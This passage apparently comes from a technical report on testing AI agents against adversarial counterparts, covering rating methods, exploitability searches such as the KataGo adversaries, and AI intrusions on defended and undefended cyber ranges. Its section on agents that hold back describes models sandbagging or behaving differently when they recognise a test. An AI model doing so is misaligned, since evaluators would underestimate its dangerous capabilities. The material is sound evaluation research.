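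*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar test of language-model agents, held as a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five text-based situations: haggling over fruit prices, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing small games on a reality show. Every team had to use the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code they wrote around it.

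Teams first tried their agents on public scenarios. For the evaluation, the organisers used 14 hidden scenarios that varied the time, the place and the number of players. These scenarios also included background characters the teams hadn't seen, based on familiar human types such as the naive altruist, the stubborn person and the person who cooperates only if others do. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but a few had uncooperative characters, to check that agents wouldn't cooperate blindly. The best entries then played each other.

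The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum (0) to its maximum (1), and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline. When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation or coordination, the average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Gemma 2 is far behind current models, so these scores are poor evidence of what agents can do now. The more lasting finding is that several participants saw markedly higher scores in development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting, but they rely on participants' accounts, and the hidden scenarios may have been harder.

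A small performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar counterparts can reflect weak strategies rather than good generalization. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) tested game strategies written by language models against five opponents used during development and five held-out ones, with 20 games per opponent in each of three runs. One method avoided overfitting only because it never learned strong strategies.

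Test designers can also leak test behaviours into training, especially if they use language models to write the counterparts. *PopGen* (2026) uses language models to generate varied partners for training a cooperative agent. The researchers never showed those models the behaviours reserved for the test. Otherwise the models could have written training partners that resembled the test partners, and the test would no longer have measured how the agent handles unfamiliar partners.

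Whether a dangerous-capability test should hide the counterparts from the agent beforehand depends on the claim being tested. If the tester wants to know how often an agent would get into networks it has never seen, the defenders should be new to the agent, because practice on them would inflate the score. But if the claim is that the agent *cannot* get past a particular product, hiding the product makes the agent look safer than it is, since a real intruder could buy a copy and practise on it. Melting Pot's exploiters, which trained against the test bots, are closer to a test of that second claim. Their scores still aren't a reliable upper limit, because in some games the bots were so strong that the exploiters failed to learn from playing them, and agents that had improved gradually against opponents of their own level did better.

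### Keeping a counterpart the same

A scripted program's strategy is in its code, but a language-model counterpart's strategy depends on a good deal more. Carro and colleagues list the details that identify an evaluated system and its working conditions, and the same list suits a counterpart:

- The exact model version, any fine-tuning, and how the tester gains access to it. An assistant product may add instructions that the raw model doesn't receive. Providers can also change or withdraw a hosted model, so a downloaded one is safer if somebody will need to repeat the test next year.
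- The tools it has, and the computation it may use for each reply. A defender that can isolate a machine has options that a defender limited to sending warnings lacks.
- The sampling settings, chiefly the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.

The tester should also include the full prompt and a rule about memory. A defender that keeps notes from one run to the next is an adaptive counterpart, even if it has a different label in the test plan. Wiping the model's memory may not be enough, because logs, alert queues and lists of blocked accounts also hold traces of earlier runs.

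Setting the temperature to zero makes the counterpart's replies more alike, but this isn't always an improvement. A committed strategy may include randomness, and removing that randomness can let the agent succeed by using a predictable pattern that the real defender doesn't have.

Even with all of this written down, the counterpart may not behave as its designer intended. Melting Pot's check of 10 to 30 episodes will catch a bot that ignores its role, but it can easily miss occasional lapses. A bot that departs from its strategy in one run in twenty has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a lapse (0.95¹⁰) and a 21% chance of completing thirty.

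In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues had a language model read each team's code, summarise the strategy it was meant to produce, and judge whether the agent's logged actions matched. The model found inconsistencies, and the researchers attributed many of the agents' failures to the limits of the agents' underlying model. This check covered the agents being evaluated, but testers could check counterparts the same way, ideally with a person rereading some of the logs. Testers can also replay a standard sequence of actions against the counterpart at the start, middle and end of the test. If the counterpart's behaviour is random, they should repeat the sequence enough times at each point to compare how often each response occurs.

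### The endpoint-protection study

A tester who buys a defender instead of building one may be unable to keep it fixed. Prinos and Brush (2026) had this problem in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* when they compared two AI agents that choose security settings. The agents configured Microsoft Defender XDR, an endpoint-protection product that watches individual computers and blocks suspicious activity. Some blocks come from rules the customer switches on. Others come from an automatic response system that can contain a user account without anyone's approval, and its decision logic is not public.

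One agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other used a small security model from Cisco. In each round, the agent picked rules for a laboratory network of eight computers, a commercial attack program called NodeZero tried to break in, and the agent received the results before picking again. Each attack took one to two hours. The 20 attacks ran over nine days, in four pairs of trials. The two trials in each pair shared an initial attack, run with no rules switched on. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero.

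The product recorded 111 containment events during an initial attack on 18 May and 991 on the same network on 20 May, with no rules switched on either day. Neither the researchers nor their agents had changed the configuration, but an agent tested on the second day would have worked with a much more active product.

Prinos and Brush attribute the increase to the product's evolving behaviour, but part of it may have come from their own earlier runs. Old alerts had raised the computers' risk ratings, which led the product to cut later attacks short, and several tests recorded almost nothing. The researchers introduced a full clean-up between runs only after the second pair of trials. But the effects of earlier runs probably don't explain the whole increase. In the fourth pair, the Cisco agent proposed only leaving one setting off, which was already the default, yet the containment events counted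 in the comparison rose from 71 to 924. Even then the clean-up may have been incomplete, because somebody had to release contained users by hand. NodeZero also varied its attacks from run to run. The experiment can't separate these causes, but any of them would spoil a comparison between agents tested on different days.

Rules chosen by the Claude agent produced only 1.8% of the blocks observed in its trials, and rules chosen by the Cisco agent only 0.7%. The automatic system produced the rest. These percentages are rough, because the product reports a rule's blocks at most once an hour for each process, so the agents' true share may be higher. In the second pair, both agents ended up with the same three rules, but containment events rose by 276 for the Claude agent and fell by 25 for the Cisco agent. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that Claude was better at the job.

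Prinos and Brush recommend tracing each block to its cause and reporting the agent's share and the product's share side by side. Turning off the automatic response would isolate the agent's effect, but Microsoft's default is full automation, so the result might not carry over to an ordinary company. The same applies when the evaluated agent is the intruder and the product is its opponent. Alternating between two intruders over the same days, and repeating a standard attack throughout, would at least keep a change in the product from favouring one of them.

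### Averages and extremes

Suppose the counterparts have stayed fixed and the tester has a success rate for each agent against each of them. The obvious summary is the average, which works badly in this example:

| | Counterpart 1 | Counterpart 2 | Counterpart 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean if counterpart 1 appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.675 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

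The means are equal although the agents are very different. Adding a copy of counterpart 1 raises A's mean to (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.0)/4 = 0.675 and puts A ahead, without any change in what it can do. Adding a copy of counterpart 3 instead lowers A's mean to 0.45. Exact copies are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice when three defenders with different names share a model and behave almost identically.

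A tester who knows how common each kind of counterpart is should use those frequencies as the weights. If counterpart 3 guards six networks in ten, A's score would be 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, well below B's. If it guards only one in ten, A's score would be 0.81. Using equal weights means assuming that all three counterparts are equally common, which testers seldom justify.

Another option is to report an extreme. *PopGen* reports the lowest team reward against held-out partners, which is sensible for a cooperative agent because people want to know whether it can let them down. For a dangerous capability, the lowest score can make an agent look safer than it is. Agent A's lowest score is zero, so a rule based on that score would clear an agent that gets past two of the three defenders nine times in ten. The lowest score shows whether some defence in the set stops the agent, but the highest score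 is a better guide to whether it could do serious harm somewhere.

Extremes are also noisier than averages. Suppose B's true success rate is 0.6 against every counterpart, and the tester runs B 20 times against each of three counterparts. The lowest measured rate will average about 0.51 and the highest about 0.69. With ten counterparts, the lowest will average about 0.43, although B's true rate is still 0.6. The tester can correct for this by using one set of runs to find the extreme counterpart and fresh runs to measure B's score against it.

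### Cycles, duplicates and ratings

When many agents play each other, testers often give each one a single rating. The best known is Elo, which comes from chess. The predicted probability that player *i* beats player *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A 200-point Elo lead corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. The formula can't represent cycles. Rock, paper and scissors would all get the same rating, so Elo would predict even odds when paper plays rock, even though paper always wins.

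*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network, which judges positions, won 70% of its games against a version that used a policy network, which proposes moves. The policy version always beat a third program, Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five others gave the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

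*Beyond Static Evaluation* reports a smaller mismatch, in which one method for developing strategies beat another in direct matches despite scoring lower on the benchmark. Ranking two intruders would be similarly difficult if one were better against hardened networks and the other against monitored ones, because the ranking would depend on the defence.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which takes the counterparts' weights from an imaginary two-player game. One player picks an evaluated agent and tries to raise the score, while the other picks a counterpart and tries to lower it. Each may randomize its choice. Each counterpart's weight in the average is the probability that the second player picks it at equilibrium. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

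In the example with A and B, let *w* be the weight on counterpart 3. A scores 0.9(1 − *w*), and B scores 0.6 whatever *w* is. The player choosing counterparts therefore can't hold both agents below 0.6, but can hold both to at most 0.6 by making *w* at least 1/3. The most even choice is 1/3 for each counterpart, which gives both agents 0.6. Adding the copy of counterpart 1 doesn't change these scores. *w* must still be at least 1/3, so the most even choice gives counterpart 3 a weight of 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 equally among the other three, and A still scores 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

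The same example shows a weakness, because any *w* from 1/3 to 1 is an equilibrium and A's score could therefore have been anything from 0.6 down to 0. The tie-breaking rule determined the score, and that rule does not depend on how common counterpart 3 is.

Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights depend on which agents and counterparts are in the pool, and that they can jump after a tiny change in the scores. In one of their three-player examples, two players have half the weight each until a small change gives all of it to one of them. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't let the user choose the weights and that it assumes an adversarial setting. That assumption matters for dangerous capabilities because a defender that every agent beats easily may get no weight, even though many real networks may have such a defender.

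Other methods have different drawbacks. Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo with extra numbers that capture cycles, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that this *multidimensional Elo* can still be manipulated by adding copies. The paper also shows that Nash averaging can give counter-intuitive results. Voting methods treat each counterpart as a voter that ranks the agents, and some of them resist manipulation through copies. But votes discard the size of each difference. In a simple majority vote, A would beat B by two counterparts to one even if each of its 0.9 scores were 0.61.

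*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a further limit of Nash averaging, which covers only two players with directly opposed interests. A test with an intruder, a defender and an employee has three players, whose interests may partly coincide. With more players or mixed interests, a game can have many separate Nash equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them. Deviation ratings instead use a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a combined plan for all the players from known odds, and no player expects to gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed strategy.

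A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it in this way. In equilibrium the gain is never positive, so the best possible rating is zero, and a rating of −0.1 means switching would lower the payoff by 0.1 on average. To settle on one set of ratings, the method minimizes the largest gain, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats for the rest. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when somebody adds a copy of a strategy. They aren't success rates, so a tester can't compare them with a threshold such as 0.8. They also don't account for types of defender missing from the test.

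The choice of method doesn't always matter. Smith and colleagues ranked the Concordia entries by Elo and by three voting methods, and the same three agents took the top three places each time. Where the methods disagree, the full table of scores is more useful than any of the ratings, because readers can weight the scores to fit their own networks.

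## Searching for the strongest play on each side

Even a full table of scores covers only the attacks the agent tried and the defenders people built, so it can make the agent seem more or less dangerous than it is.

In the earlier example with two attacks and three defences, an agent that uses attack E and never thinks of Q gets into the hardened network with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6. The score is too low because the agent hasn't found its best response, and a reader may wrongly conclude that hardening works. A flaw in the counterpart causes the opposite error. If the tester's monitoring program stops reading alarms once its log file is full, an agent that discovers this may reach the target file nearly every time, although no real security team has that weakness. The score is accurate for this program but too high for the real defenders that the program represents.

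### Exploitability

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much it loses, relative to optimal play, when the other side plays a best response to it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the loss for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

δᵢ(πᵢ) = vᵢ\* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

Here πᵢ is player *i*'s strategy, b(πᵢ) is the opponent's best response to it, and vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)) is player *i*'s average payoff against that response. The *value of the game*, vᵢ\*, is player *i*'s payoff when both sides play optimally.

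In the example, the attacker's success rate is about 0.38 when both sides play optimally. If the defender always hardens, an attacker who replies with Q has a success rate of 0.6, so always hardening has an exploitability of 0.6 − 0.38 = 0.22. Doing nothing has an exploitability of 0.52, and the 5/9 mix has an exploitability of zero. If the attacker always uses E, a defender who replies by hardening holds the success rate to 0.2, so always using E has an exploitability of 0.38 − 0.2 = 0.18.

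Nobody knows the value of the game for a real network, but it cancels out when you add the two sides' gaps from it. For the attacker who always uses E and the defender who always hardens, the sum is (0.6 − 0.38) + (0.38 − 0.2) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The tester therefore needs only the two best responses. Timbers and colleagues divide this sum by the number of players to get the exploitability of the pair. A tester who cares about only one side can report how well the best response to it does.

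### Freezing one side

An exact best response takes a pass through every situation that can arise, which is impossible in a large game. Researchers estimate it instead:

1. They freeze one side's strategy. The other side then has an ordinary single-player problem, because nothing around it is learning any more.
2. They search for a strategy that does well against the frozen one, or train an agent to find it.
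3. They play the result against the frozen side and report the gain and what the search cost.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Small networks trained against an early version of Solly, which had only 10,000 training steps, won about 1.0 per round on average. They won less against later versions, either because Solly had fewer weaknesses or because the remaining ones were harder for a small network to find.

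Every such estimate is a lower bound on exploitability, because the opponent could really play whatever strategy the search finds, and the true best response does at least as well. Even if the search finds nothing, the true figure could be higher. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and could exploit the version saved after 50,000 training batches, but none of those saved after 100,000 or more. They think the search failed on the later versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The program did have weaknesses, since it couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

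Testing an agent against a strong all-round opponent doesn't replace searching for the strongest play against that agent. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly optimal player against a very weak one, and the strong player won only 30% of what a best response could have won. Similarly, choosing at random is optimal in rock-paper-scissors, but it only breaks even against somebody who always plays rock, when playing paper would win every round. An intruder that does well against most defences can likewise miss a particular defence's one weakness.

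### Local best response in poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Each player has two private cards and may bet any number of their remaining chips. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a search for this game that takes little computation. It requires knowing how the bot under test would play every hand it might be holding.

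The search keeps a probability for each pair of cards the bot could have. After each of the bot's moves, it multiplies every probability by the chance that the bot would have made that move with those cards, then rescales them to add up to one. From these it computes *w*, its own chance of winning if the hand is played out. It then picks the most profitable action, on the assumption that nobody bets again. If *c* is the cost of calling, calling is worth

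w × pot − (1 − w) × c

A raise of *r* chips may also make the bot fold. If it folds with probability *f*, and *w′* is the chance of beating the hands it keeps, the raise is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + r) − (1 − w′) × (c + r)]

With 100 chips in the pot, 50 to call and w = 0.4, calling is worth 40 − 30 = 10 chips. A raise of 100 with f = 0.5 and w′ = 0.3 is worth 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 105) = 27.5 chips, so the search chooses to raise.

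Lisý and Bowling tried this on four bots from an annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. The top three bots had beaten each other by less than 24 of these units per hand, but local best response won more than 3,180 per hand from every bot it faced. That is more than four times the 750 per hand that a player loses by always folding.

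The result depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the search. It won 574 per hand from the University of Alberta's 2014 bot when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in all four betting rounds, but 4,675 per hand when they allowed those bets only in the last two. The search looks just one move ahead, so it bet too much too early when it was allowed to.

Local best response also failed against a bot that took full account of its cards but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. Restricted to the same four actions, local best response lost 536 per hand, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the bot's weakness. A full best response with those actions would have won 90, and local best response won 2,403 when it could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds.

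### Adversaries for Go programs

The best-known searches of this kind attacked Go programs between 2022 and 2024. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained *adversarial policies* against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. An adversarial policy is a strategy designed to make a particular opponent play badly.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and KataGo didn't learn from the games. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones.

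Training the first adversary used 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules that computers use. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the search on the patched version and found a different weakness, involving large circular groups of stones. Training the new adversary, which amateur players can beat, used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

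KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table, the program examined 4,096 positions per move, except in the last row, where it examined 65,536.

| Program | Defence | Best adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
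|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of training on attack positions | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of the same | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of the same | 75% | 9% |
| The researchers' version of KataGo | Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 59% | 26% |
| A new program | A different kind of neural network | 78% | 467% |

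The first row's figure is 10% rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because the two papers estimate KataGo's compute differently. The last row's 467% includes the compute used to train an older adversary that the researchers started from. The extra training alone took less compute than training the program did.

Training on a known attack usually stopped that attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo examined just 32 positions per move. The adversary reached the 47% shown in the table only after the researchers trained it further. A defence's record against a known attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a new search would find one that works.

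The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that more defensive training weakened KataGo, because the adversaries changed too. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them. The final adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

They also propose measuring robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a stated share of games. This measure can distinguish a chess player who loses to one obscure line from one who always resigns, although both are maximally exploitable, as Timbers and colleagues point out. But nobody can try every training method, so an experiment gives only an upper bound on the compute required.

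A tester still needs to know whether a win depends on a quirk of one counterpart. Wang and colleagues ran their adversary, without retraining, against two other strong Go programs, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its new opponents' moves. A Go expert on the team then learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Timbers and colleagues found a Go exploit that would transfer less well to human play because it relied on computer scoring. Human players would have counted the same final board as a loss. A tester could run a similar check on a successful intrusion by replaying it against a separately built defender.

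### Language-model agents

The evidence from language models is newer and comes mostly from small games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used three games in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better by cooperating. One was a disguised version of the prisoner's dilemma, and another let the players send messages before dividing coins. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy and could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily. The researchers ran that model with low thinking effort, so it may not have played as well as it could.

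They also trained an agent to cooperate while punishing greed, froze it, and let another agent learn against it. The learner failed to exploit it. The Go results are a reason for caution, because a different learning method might succeed. The formula for exploitability also needs to be applied carefully in these games, since one player's gain isn't always the other's loss.

If the counterpart keeps learning, an agent can influence what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can be influenced this way, although the experiments used one small model and games with two actions per player. No comparable result establishes how much searching for strategies through training would help against a frontier model defending a real network.

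### Elicitation budgets

For the evaluated agent, elicitation is the search for a best response, and the result depends on how much the tester spends. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured this with an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model with public weights. The agent had to recover hidden strings in security puzzles from a high-school competition, with no defender opposing it. The researchers used 54 puzzles for development and kept 36 for the test. They allowed 8 hours of computation on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models.

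The baseline agent solved a test puzzle on a single attempt with probability 0.58. Within the budget, the researchers raised that probability by more than 40%, to above 0.81.

Some of this gain may come from the measure. For puzzles that the agent can restart, Wei and colleagues use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* recorded runs succeeded, the standard estimate is

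pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Three successes in 12 runs give a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@4 of 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75. If the agent had a 0.58 chance on every puzzle, two independent attempts would give 1 − 0.42² = 0.82, a gain of 42% without any improvement in skill. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so second attempts usually help less than this.

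Counting several attempts is fair when failure has no consequences. Wei and colleagues count only one attempt when failures leave traces, such as a locked account. Counting one attempt is the better measure against a security team, which may be on alert after the first failure.

Earlier cyber evaluations allowed very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 10 in the British and American government institutes' test of o1, 12 in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and showing readers that it has. Even then, the plateau applies only to that way of using the budget, and in their experiments another simple method outperformed plain repetition.

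Giving both sides equal budgets may bring one close to its best play and leave the other well short. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares the cost of offensive puzzles with that of defensive investigations in security logs. Success on the offensive tasks kept climbing as spending rose, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls. However, the defensive tasks didn't involve a live intruder, and extra spending might help a defender more against one.

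### Agents that hold back

More attempts won't reveal a capability the model is concealing. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It may also recognise a test, perhaps because the network looks artificial, and behave differently than it would elsewhere. If it holds back on every attempt, the score levels off just as it would if the model had reached its limit.

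If the intruder holds back, a success is still evidence of capability, but a low score is only a lower bound, and the tester doesn't know how far it falls below the intruder's actual capability. If a language model plays the defender and holds back, the intruder looks more capable than it is. If both hold back, the tester can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

Casper (2024), in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, argues that testing only a model's inputs and outputs gives a lower bound on the harm it could do. He and his colleagues tried ten kinds of attack to recover harmful biological knowledge from 50 models trained in various ways to suppress it. Five changed only the input, and five altered the model itself. The strongest was a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and none of the models resisted it well. These models weren't deliberately underperforming,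 so it is uncertain how well the method would work on one that was. Even so, a large jump in a model's score after a little fine-tuning would be a reason to distrust the original low score.

### When the budget runs out

A tester who wants to show that an agent has a capability can stop searching once the agent passes the threshold on enough fresh runs. For other claims, the tester should fix a stopping rule in advance. The rule could be to stop when doubling the search budget adds less than 0.02 to the success rate in each of three searches from different starting points. Different starting points matter because a single search can get stuck, as several of the Go adversaries did.

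Testers also need to test the search itself. Lisý and Bowling tried their search on a poker player who always calls, against whom a best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. The search won 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two. A tester can similarly plant a known weakness in a copy of the defender and record whether the search finds it and how much effort that takes.

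If the money runs out before both searches are finished, what the score means depends on which one is unfinished. An unfinished search for attacks against a fixed defence gives a lower bound on what the agent could achieve. If the attack is fixed and the search for defences is unfinished, the score is an upper bound on the attack's success rate against the best defence. If both searches are unfinished, the score can be above or below the value of the game.

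A useful report gives the budget on each side, the access each search had, and how the score was changing when the search stopped. For example:

> The agent reached the file in 45 of 100 fresh runs, using an attack found by three searches of 200 GPU-hours each. The searches could query a frozen copy of the defender without limit. The defender had 20 GPU-hours of tuning before the testers froze it. The last doubling of the search compute raised the success rate from 36% to 45%. The searches found two of the three weaknesses planted in a test copy.

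The agent would probably do better with more preparation, and the defender had a tenth of the tuning that went into a single search for attacks.

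## Cyber tests with and without an active defender

A simulated network is a *defended range* if a person, program or AI agent detects and responds to intrusion while the test runs. Many tests of AI intruders use static ranges, which have no defender, so testers have no defender tuning or budget to report. More recently, a few research teams have run the same test with a defence switched off and then on.

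### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Experts build each of its ranges around a chain of weaknesses that the agent has to find and use in order. The agent starts with access to the network.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos in 6 of 10.

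Ten attempts aren't enough to tell models apart very well. If the two versions of Mythos were equally capable, a gap this large in the newer one's favour would appear by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, so the improvement is probably real.

Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Scores were still rising at that limit, so a higher one would probably have produced more successes. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. AISI also notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts.

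### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate, management and research work. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route to the goal. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials for the company's systems, and had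 to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and gave them no internet access.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security. One more run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was its fastest run. The median better indicates how long a security team would have had to notice the model.

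The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services without first getting past the outer machines. In AISI's words, quoted by Mathur, they began "from a position of assumed compromise". The runs are therefore evidence about what an intruder already partly inside the network could do. AISI plans to correct the mistake in the next version and to test agents starting from both outside and inside. Testing both seems wise, because a company that stops most intruders at the perimeter still needs to know what the rest could do.

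The Zero Energy range ran automated endpoint protection, so it wasn't purely static. But no person or AI agent investigated alarms, cut off the intruder or changed the rules, so it was closer to the scripted network in the file example than to the staffed one.

Other details of the set-up probably helped the intruder. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines, and the systems' security updates dated from before September 2026. Unlike a real company, the range had no employees to fool and no neglected old systems to exploit, which could have helped the defender, but it also had no cloud-based security tools, which could have helped the intruder.

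AISI calls the results a floor, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. That is sound for this range, but the models might do worse on a network that people are watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results provide no evidence that the models would do at least as well there.

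### Adding an AI defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI intruder on the same networks with and without an AI defender. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agents' software and one of the defender models, or at CYBER RANGES, which supplied the professional ranges. Both companies would benefit if customers decided that ranges need AI defenders.

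The intruder in every defended run was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. The researchers began with MHBench, an open-source platform of small simulated networks, and gave each session an hour. The intruder had to collect *flags*, short strings hidden on the target machines. With no defender it took 67 of the 164 flags on eight networks. The researchers then added defenders to two of those networks, in three arrangements:

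| Defender | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent, on a single machine chosen as a possible bottleneck | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine and model |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central agent with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A lone defender did little to stop the intruder, who could go through a similar, unguarded machine. A central agent was as effective as many separate agents and much cheaper. When Opus 4.6 defended the larger network, the central agent cost $1.31, compared with $63 for thirty separate agents.

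The zeros on the larger network overstate how well the defense worked, because the defenders got them by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. This would have left a real company unable to work, but the researchers scored only the flags, so unplugging the network would have earned the same score.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report "defence success", the percentage of flags that the intruder failed to take. On the larger network, a defender on one of the database servers scored 33%. But the intruder never reached the part of the network that the defender was guarding, and it took 20 flags, the same number as with no defender. The 33% comes from ten flags that the intruder would have missed anyway.

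That arrangement also gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The intruder took its first flag after 22 minutes with no defender, 26 minutes with Opus 4.6 defending and 51 minutes with alias2-mini defending. The intruder never met either defender, so neither is likely to have caused the delays. Differences of almost half an hour may therefore be noise, and the researchers give only one result for each arrangement.

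### Ten sessions on professional ranges

The researchers then moved to two ranges that are more realistic and are used for professional training. Range A models a company's network, and range B models a healthcare provider and a government agency. The researchers counted how many machines the intruder took over completely.

| Range | Defender | Length of session | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
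| A | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| A | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| A | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
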